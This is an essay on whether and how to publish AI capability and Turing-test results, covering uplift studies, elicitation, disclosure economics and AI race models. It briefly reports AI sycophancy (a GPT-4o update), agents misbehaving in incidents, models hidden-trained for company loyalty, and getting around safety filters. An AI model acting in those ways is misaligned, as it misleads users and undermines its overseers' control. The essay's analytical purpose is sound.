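# Whether and how to report AI capability and Turing-style test results to the public

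## AI tests and the ways their results reach the public

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The developer, meaning the company or group that trains the system, usually runs several before releasing a model, and universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes run their own. Some results appear in public documents, and others are never released. Whoever holds a result has to decide whether to publish it, in what form, and how much to publicise it. This decision is hard because the same figures that let an outsider check a developer's claim can also help someone misuse the model.

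A system's capability differs from its propensity, which is how it tends to behave. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two and describes current methods as unreliable for measuring either. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it.

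### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. BioBasicsBench, released in November 2026, consists of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an AI agent (a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools) must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces the benchmark and reports how the company's own models did on it. Companies in the field commonly publish their own models' results on benchmarks they created, and doing so is not a sign of misconduct.

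Benchmarks are attractive because anyone who has the questions can give them to the next model too, but it is less clear what a score means outside the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. The model will probably also answer about 60% of further questions from that set correctly. But real attacks on computers are not drawn from the set, so the score is only limited evidence of how the model would do in them.

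### Expert evaluations of dangerous skills

A quiz is weak evidence of whether a model has a skill that could lead to deaths. Specialists such as virologists and security researchers therefore build tests around the particular harm they fear. One demanding kind of test is the uplift study, which compares people working with a model to people working without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomized trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus what were then the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither group received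 a protocol. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. When the researchers later pooled the data, they estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling.

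Two other papers suggest that "AI does not help novices make viruses" is too hasty a summary of the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models beat novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks of biology tasks done at a computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) examined the trial participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the task that involved joining pieces of DNA, 27 people in the AI group had used the wrong pieces, and the models had often given bad advice. Of the 29 people who had both the right pieces and the right method, 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held the others back. The trial's result is sound but applies to mid-2025, as its title states, and a summary that omits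 the date is misleading.

An uplift study can also compare AI models. In a small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked people to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test is based on a parlour game rather than a list of tasks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and looked for something one could try instead. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator questions them both and tries to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the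 interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Later in the paper, the machine's rival is a man. In the version most people now know, a machine and a human of either sex each try to persuade the interrogator that they are the human. A Turing-style test is any test descended from this game in which judges try to tell a machine's behaviour from a human's.

Turing-style tests come in two formats. In the three-party format, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and picks the human. In the two-party format, the judge talks to a single hidden partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing helped shape both. He remarked in 1950 that examiners already play the game without the third player when they question a student aloud to find out whether the student understands a subject or has learnt it parrot-fashion. In a 1952 radio broadcast,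 he described a jury that interrogates one hidden player at a time. According to OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he also saw a risk that jurors who dread the embarrassment of being fooled might call every player a machine without proper thought.

A Turing test's format affects what its score means. In a three-party test, a judge who guesses at random picks the machine as the human half the time, so 50% is a natural point of comparison. In a two-party test, a suspicious judge lowers every partner's score, including a human's. Jones and Bergen preferred three parties in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) for this reason, and because the judge can compare the human and the machine directly. They had earlier used two parties, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), because that format is easier to run and the result does not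 depend on how human a third player seems.

Turing also predicted in his paper that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In other words, the interrogator would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Some later writers have treated the figures in this prediction as the rules for passing.

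Turing set no pass mark for his test. His 70% figure was part of a prediction about how far computers would have come by the end of the century, and an interrogator who is right 70% of the time still does much better than chance. OECS points out that he also didn't fix the length of a game or the number of games. Scholars have since used different criteria. Some adopt the 70% figure, some ask whether the machine passes for the human more often than chance, and some compare the interrogator's mistakes with those in the original man-and-woman game. A headline saying that a machine has "passed the Turing test" could be based on any of these criteria.

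Turing wrote of his own forecasts that "no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs". He saw no harm in publishing conjectures as long as readers could tell them from proved facts.

### Elicitation and mitigation

The same model can produce very different results depending on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to draw out its best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. In the test by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games when it was told only to convince the judge that it was human, and 73% when it was also told to play an introverted young person who uses slang.

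Barnett and Thiergart describe a wider gap. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

Success on an AI test is stronger evidence than failure. A system that does something in a test can do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may not have been tested hard enough, and testers have no known method for determining which. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a test result only as a lower bound on a system's ability. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments, which try to draw out a system's abilities, in its best-practice document on running evaluations.

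A mitigation is a safeguard that the developer adds to a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its output. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial on models without safety classifiers, the programs that scan a conversation for dangerous material and can block it. That was sensible for a study of what a novice could learn from the models, but a customer using the ordinary product might have met more refusals. A score with the safeguards off describes what someone could get out of the model after stealing it or getting around its filters, so readers who want to know about the product on sale need a score with the safeguards on.

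### How a result travels

Results reach the public by several routes, which differ a good deal in who reads the text before everyone else does.

| Route | Who writes it | Who checks it before it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint (a paper that researchers post online before peer review) | The researchers | The researchers themselves; the hosting site screens only for topic and form |
| Journal article | The researchers | An editor and, usually, two or more outside specialists |
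| Model report (also "system card" or "model card"), which describes a model and its test results | The developer | The developer's own staff; outside testers sometimes contribute a part |
| Leaderboard (a running table of scores) | Whoever maintains the table | The maintainer, though some tables accept scores that developers send in |
| Outside evaluator's report | A person or body that is not part of the developer | The evaluator's colleagues; a developer that gave special access may see it first |
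| Government institute's report | The institute's staff | Officials at the institute; the developer may comment on a draft |
| Press release | The press office of the organisation with the news | The organisation's management |
| Social media post | Anyone | Often nobody but the writer |

The categories are less exact than they look in a table. The Turing test paper by Jones and Bergen went online as a preprint marked "under review", so the public could read it before peer review was finished. Standards vary even within one organisation. METR warns that its research notes, including the uplift pilot, get less review than its research posts and may not reflect the views of METR as a whole.

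Leaderboards don't cover every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR has limited staff and may skip some models, so a model's absence is not evidence that anyone hid a bad score.

Outside evaluators may test models that anyone can use, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues did in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They may also negotiate access to a developer's unreleased models and private information, which can come with conditions on what they publish. Government institutes also test named models. On 13 April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers now cite it in work such as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

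Many results reach the public by more than one route. METR released its first Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most capable internal models at four developers, as a report, a website and a thread on the social network X, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The text generally gets shorter as it passes from the full report to the public. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gives editors the "key highlights" of a very long document.

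When METR updated its time-horizon chart in November 2026, *MIT Technology Review* wrote about it, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised the magazine's article. Readers of that summary got the results through two retellings, and the magazine said people had already often misread the chart.

### Disclosure, detail and prominence

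People who argue about "publishing" a test result may mean different things by the word. Some may mean disclosure, which is whether outsiders learn that the test took place and how it came out. Others may mean how much detail comes with the result, such as the questions, prompts, transcripts and number of attempts. Others may be concerned with prominence, since a finding on page 140 of a model report reaches a very different audience from the same finding in a launch-day video, even though both are public.

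METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that conclusions can reach the public without much of the evidence behind them. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove non-public information from the text before publication, while METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

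The public could see the study's result but not most of the best evidence. The result was also prominent, and Newsroom America reported that its suggestion of a twofold speed-up had set off fears of AI that improves itself without human help. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, posted anonymised transcripts of every conversation in their experiment, so sceptics can read exactly what the judges read.

Someone might want the public to know that a model can help with dangerous laboratory work, but object to publishing the prompts that got it to help, and prefer a sober technical report to a viral thread. These views are consistent, but a person couldn't express them all in a simple vote for or against publication.

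## Why publish results, and whether developers would do so unprompted

By September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to work on safety. People began to discuss how outside evaluators could verify the companies' safety promises. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thought this was premature, because developers' public claims about the risk of losing control of AI were too vague to confirm or refute, and no company had made claims that covered all the important questions.

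Cotra, who works at METR, wants developers and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and to publish as much as possible of the basis for their conclusions, which she calls "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying outright, but they could form their own view of the hard scientific questions. Her essay is about loss of control, and the evidence she wants includes how companies train and monitor their models, but the three benefits she expects from openness also apply to capability results.

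### Cotra's three arguments

Developers learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. Sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so researchers read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how they handle practical problems such as monitoring. Shared safety standards would require companies to know each other's methods in enough detail to try them on their own models. Cotra says the public documents rarely include that much detail.

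The most useful details are often the most commercially valuable, like the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research. Sharing them privately with other companies would inform the same competitors as publishing them. Cotra adds that people have tried such exchanges and found them very difficult. Her argument is therefore strongest for methods that make a model safer without making it more capable.

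Publication also lets scientists outside the companies join the discussion. They come from a different social environment and, in Cotra's view, have better incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them too but they gain much less than company staff when development speeds up. She expects their involvement would lead the industry to strike a different balance between safety and speed.

One could object that this only requires telling the right experts in confidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews that outside evaluators carry out inside a company, notes that publishing nothing minimises the risks of disclosure and may make developers more willing to let evaluators in. But then nobody else can judge the scope, quality or conclusions of the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix a serious problem.

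Secrecy can also make the experts' own work worse. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report. Every question to the companies needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so METR couldn't ask open-ended questions such as how a company trains its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the material, and when they were free to talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up.

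Cotra also argues that publishing the evidence and methods makes it easier to see which evaluators are competent. If an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was any good, and a developer could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

But evaluators who insist on publishing may lose access, because developers decide whom to let in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 developers, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out perfect openness. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the evidence about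 as well as she can, although a scientist outside METR would be a better judge of that.

### Public consent and informed policy

Cotra's essay on research transparency also argues that the public has a right to know how developers trained their AI systems, because she expects these systems to become basic infrastructure that makes millions of consequential decisions a day. For example, full openness would make it much harder for a company to secretly train a model to be loyal to the company. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites the AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who argue that society can't deliberate about regulation if the public and many experts don't know what companies are building.

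However, people often consent through representatives. Few patients read the trial data behind a medicine, and most are content to rely on a regulator that has read it. This is a good reason to doubt that public consent requires publishing every transcript. But patients can at least find out that the trials took place and what the regulator decided. The argument from consent therefore supports telling the public that a test took place and what its main result was, but it is a much weaker argument for publishing the prompts.

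Publishing results helps officials, who have to know what a model can do before they decide what safeguards it needs or who may use it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, used different methods, and often published results too vague to inform policy.

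Officials can get this information privately. Transformer argues that if a developer learns that its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and government officials must know immediately. That argument supports telling them privately, but not publishing the result. Bowen and colleagues also distinguish between private and public reporting, recommending that the law require developers to give approved government bodies their results with and without safeguards, and that it set a minimum standard for public reports.

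The public minimum still matters because officials can be mistaken or slow, and outsiders can't point this out if they don't know about a result. Outside experts may also find flaws in the tests. Transformer's example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The company's own testing missed the problem, which outsiders might have caught.

### The risk of misreading

The public may also misread published results. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that developers often test different things, and that when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. A reader who compares two such scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

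But people who see no results also form opinions, and these can be worse. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Some participants learnt nothing about the systems' quality. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the bad systems also had a high score. A group of 30 saw complete information.

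Participants with no information used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. The imperfect label improved decisions enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it helped less when nine in ten were bad. Even participants who could see which system was good handed over only about 58% of their decisions to AI, and they earned about 20% less than if they had handed over all of them.

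The experiment shows that simple, incomplete information can help people, and that withholding information does not protect them from error. Choosing a product is different from judging a danger, so the experiment doesn't show that the public would read a biological risk evaluation correctly. Even so, the risk that people will misread results is a better reason to report them clearly than to withhold them.

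### Why silence might give a developer away

Even if developers should publish their results, they may not need to be forced to. A developer with a good result wants people to know about it, and people can infer that a developer that says nothing has a bad one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that these pressures can be enough to get all the evidence disclosed, provided that everyone can prove any true claim.

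Suppose that developers' models range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, every developer has tested its model, and nobody can fake a result. If no one published, outsiders would assume that each model had the average quality, 50, so every developer with a model above 50 would gain by publishing. The remaining models would average 25, so developers with models between 25 and 50 would publish too. Outsiders would then lower their estimate for models without published results to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer whose model scored 0 had no reason to publish.

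*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) mentions two of the standard reasons why unravelling can fail. One is that publishing involves some loss to the developer. Suppose the loss is equivalent to 10 points of quality. A developer with score x then gets x − 10 by publishing. If everyone below x is silent, outsiders value a silent developer at x/2. The two are equal when x = 20, so the bottom fifth of developers now stay silent.

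The other reason is that outsiders may not know whether there is anything to disclose.

### Dye's model

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, some managers have no evidence and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

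The same numerical example shows how this works for AI. Suppose that only a share q of developers hold a test result, and that the untested models are as good on average as the tested ones. Let t be the quality that outsiders expect of a silent developer. A developer with a result above t gains by publishing it, and a developer with a result below t does better by staying silent. The silent developers then fall into two groups:

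- A share 1 − q of all developers hold no result. Their average quality is 50.
- A share q × t/100 of all developers hold a result below t. Their average quality is t/2.

If outsiders' expectations are correct, t is the average quality of the two groups together:

t = [50(1 − q) + (qt/100)(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + qt/100]

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation:

qt² + 200(1 − q)t − 10,000(1 − q) = 0

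Its positive solution is:

t = 100(√(1 − q) − (1 − q))/q

The table applies this formula to 1,000 developers.

| Share holding a result (q) | Cut-off for publishing (t) | Silent developers | Silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 41 | 707 | 207 |
| 0.9 | about 24 | 316 | 216 |
| 0.99 | about 9 | 100 | 90 |

When half the developers hold a result, one with a score of 20 can stay silent and outsiders will treat it as a 41. Most silent developers really do have nothing to report, so outsiders can't tell which ones are hiding a low score. Raising q to 0.9 hardly changes the number of developers who hide a result, but those developers now make up about two-thirds of the silent group, so outsiders rightly assume a lower score for anyone in it. As q approaches 1, t falls towards 0 and unravelling is complete.

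### How people read silence

Dye's model assumes that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a two-player laboratory game. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. The receiver knew that the sender had a number, so silence couldn't mean there was nothing to reveal, as it can in Dye's model. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

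In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. People who follow AI news mostly lack such feedback, since they seldom find out what a silent developer knew.

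Even a modest number of trusting readers can stop the unravelling. Suppose every developer has a result, and those scoring below a cut-off t stay silent. A quarter of readers assume that a silent developer is average, at 50, while the rest correctly assume t/2. If developers care about the average opinion, the cut-off satisfies t = 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × t/2, which gives t = 20. A fifth of developers would stay silent even though everyone knew they had run the test.

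### Why an advanced developer might stay silent

In the examples so far, the developers with the worst results keep quiet. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) applies disclosure theory to AI companies and reaches a different conclusion. In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its AI can publish a warning, which helps people defend themselves but also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead. A laboratory that finds no such evidence has nothing to publish, so silence is ambiguous, as it is in Dye's model.

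The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose if a competitor speeds up, so they withhold results more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others. A larger reward for reporting raises these figures to 33% and 50%, but also makes competitors more likely to speed up. The figures rest on assumptions Ding chose for illustration and are not estimates of what real companies do. If the reasoning is right, voluntary disclosure is least effective for the most advanced developers, whose results matter most.

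Ding also considers adding a confidential channel, visible to defenders but not competitors, alongside the public one. When the original reward is slightly lower for confidential reports, 31% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger now report it, about a third of them confidentially. The figure for the others rises to 33%, all in public. This is a good argument for offering developers both private and public routes. However, the model measures reporting, competition and accidents, and does not account for public consent or the value of outside criticism.

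Some developers publish alarming results without being required to. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers one possible explanation. Its model covers cases where disclosure has a private cost or benefit that outsiders can't observe, and uncertainty about that cost can lead to systematic disclosure of bad news. Evidence that an AI model is dangerous may also be evidence that it is impressive. Publishing bad news is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's general candour than it might seem.

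### What developers have published

Google and OpenAI had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Some people argued that the promise didn't require a report on the day of release. But for weeks the public could not tell whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model.

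Published results are much rarer among Chinese developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters story about a study by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. The study covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results for 31 specific models, only nine of which had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The companies may have tested these models privately, and the lack of disclosure doesn't show that they failed a test.

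A report can also be on time but incomplete. In May 2026, OpenAI said in a published framework that it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

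OpenAI published results under an older framework, and these put Astra in the highest risk category for cyberattacks, which doesn't look like simple concealment. But the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so readers still lack the result the company had said it would produce.

Sometimes no developer wants to be the first to publish results. Online platforms rely on very few software tools to detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that the makers of these tools were slow to publish evidence of how well they worked, despite calls for it. In November 2026 OpenAI released such a tool with details of its evaluation. According to the unravelling argument, the maker of the best tool should have published such details long before.

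Developers' promises vary just as much. The review of 12 developers' safety policies scored their commitments to share evaluation results from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, having committed to share summaries with the public, governments and its own staff. Google DeepMind, which scored 43%, said it aimed to tell the authorities about certain serious risks but did not commit to publishing its results.

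Other evidence is more favourable to developers. Campsie and colleagues note that most new models from the leading developers come with some combination of published benchmark results, safety evaluations and technical reports. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs that developers choose flattering benchmarks. It estimated models' abilities from benchmarks that at least one of eight major developers had publicised and from benchmarks that none of them had, and found no statistically significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary benchmark scores, but the comparison could not detect a dangerous-capability test that a developer ran and never mentioned.

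### What a requirement would need to do

The record supports some form of requirement, since voluntary disclosure has left gaps that outsiders can't interpret. The requirement could begin with disclosing that a test took place, before extending to full results. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studied investors who sometimes know whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to know, the lower the quality at which the firm starts to disclose. Similarly, a developer would find it harder to withhold a poor result if everyone knew the test had taken place.

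*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an option that would let the public know a test took place. An evaluator announces the review, names the developer, and gives the purpose and dates, but publishes no findings. This is a very weak form of disclosure for readers who ignore silence about results. But specialists, journalists and officials who do pay attention to it could no longer explain it by supposing that there was no test.

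A duty to publish can also discourage testing, because a developer that must reveal whatever it finds may decide not to look. Ding notes that mandatory rules may change which tests companies run. For the most dangerous capabilities, a rule would therefore have to require both the tests and publication of their results.

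## When publication can do harm, and what to withhold

A rule that makes developers publish test results also has to specify what they may leave out. Publication can push competitors to work faster and less carefully, help people misuse a model, and spoil a test for later models. What to omit depends on the harm, because a competitor can learn a lot from a single score, while a criminal needs to know how to get the model to help.

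An information hazard is a harm that can come from spreading true information, such as a working recipe for a poison. Drawing attention to a danger can also do harm, even without giving details, and this is called an attention hazard. News that a model can help with biological weapons contains no instructions, but it might prompt someone who had never thought of asking a model for such help to try.

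### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

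A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

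- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth almost s − Δ.

The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This matches the formula in the paper.

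With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by holding back and slightly less than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it holds back. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the laggard would get 0.25 by holding back and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would skimp on safety and win. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

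Close races are therefore the dangerous ones in this model. A published test score could show two developers that they are close, but it could also show them that they are far apart, which makes the race safer. To find the overall effect, Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, from 0 up to a maximum μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

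| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The paper's abstract oversimplifies when it states that danger increases as teams learn more. Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, but a developer that has tested its own model is no longer completely ignorant, so its decision whether to publish is a choice between the last two columns. Publication raises the risk in two rows, lowers it in one and makes no difference in the other. As Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of the paper, public information can be safer when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

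The model also assumes that every precaution slows development. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that a team may need some safety for its AI to be effective. For example, an agent that deletes its customers' files is unsafe and hard to sell. Teams would take precautions that improve the product even in a very hostile race, so the formula probably understates how much safety a leader would choose.

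Publication also adds little to what competitors know about a model already on sale, because they can test it themselves. The race argument is mainly a reason to be careful with results from unreleased models.

### Later models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two competing states, the chance that a state wins is

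1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its capability minus its safety, compared with the same figure for its rival. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity.

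Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. In their main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous option at a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that, cutting corners raises the chance of winning too little, so even close rivals take more care. Openness about capabilities is most likely to help in the early stages of research, because research is least predictable then.

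They illustrate the argument with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learnt the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

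By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly demonstrated a real capability. It prompted President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme that he had not treated as urgent, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later.

A few cases chosen to illustrate a model can't confirm it, and the superpowers had many other reasons to compete. But the missile case shows that rivals form beliefs about each other even under secrecy. An AI developer can also boast without evidence, and a competitor that can't check the boast may assume the worst. Results that outsiders could check would have calmed the missile race, but not the race to launch a satellite.

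Models differ even on whether a large lead is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard that has little capability or is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger lead raises the risk when enmity is high, which is the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*.

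In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) judged openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good for both present and future generations. He argued that openness about source code, science and "possibly capability" could make the competition so close that no developer could win while using a safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. His uncertainty about capability seems right, because the later models depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. Those models justify caution about announcing a near-tie between hostile competitors, but not a general rule of secrecy.

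### Christiano's case for sharing

Publishing test results can also speed up AI development by attracting investment or showing researchers what to fix. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, accepted this and still argued for publishing much more. He was not a neutral party, since he wrote the essay at the request of ARC Evals (later METR), a group he had helped to start. ARC Evals had just published an evaluation without transcripts or details of the agents it tested.

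His main argument is that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company that thinks its model is weak won't spend much to prevent its theft, for example, and governments respond to dangerous capabilities only if they know about them. The people advancing AI fastest already work with the models every day, so they learn less from a published result than everyone else does.

Christiano also thought that speeding up AI now would slow it down later, because developers would use up the easy improvements sooner. He guessed that each day of acceleration from better AI agents would slow progress by half a day later, though he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He guessed too that a day of safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On these figures, society breaks even, because the half day it gains later is worth as much as the day it loses now.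 If it gains no time later, it loses the full day.

Overall, he estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration, but called this a "wild guess". The ratio is useful as a statement of his view, but it isn't based on data. Both sides of it have also changed since 2023, because investors no longer need benchmark scores to know that AI is important, and officials need them less than they did.

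*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* defends agents built on language models as an unusually safe kind of AI, because they work through steps that people can follow. Critics attacked this claim most. In the comments, one reader expected developers to train agents directly on complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to audit, but still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another pointed out that someone can accept the essay's argument about understanding without accepting the one about agents.

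Another comment raised the worry that developers would compete for the best score on a dangerous-capability test. It suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. A member of the evaluation team replied that the team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which has a similar effect.

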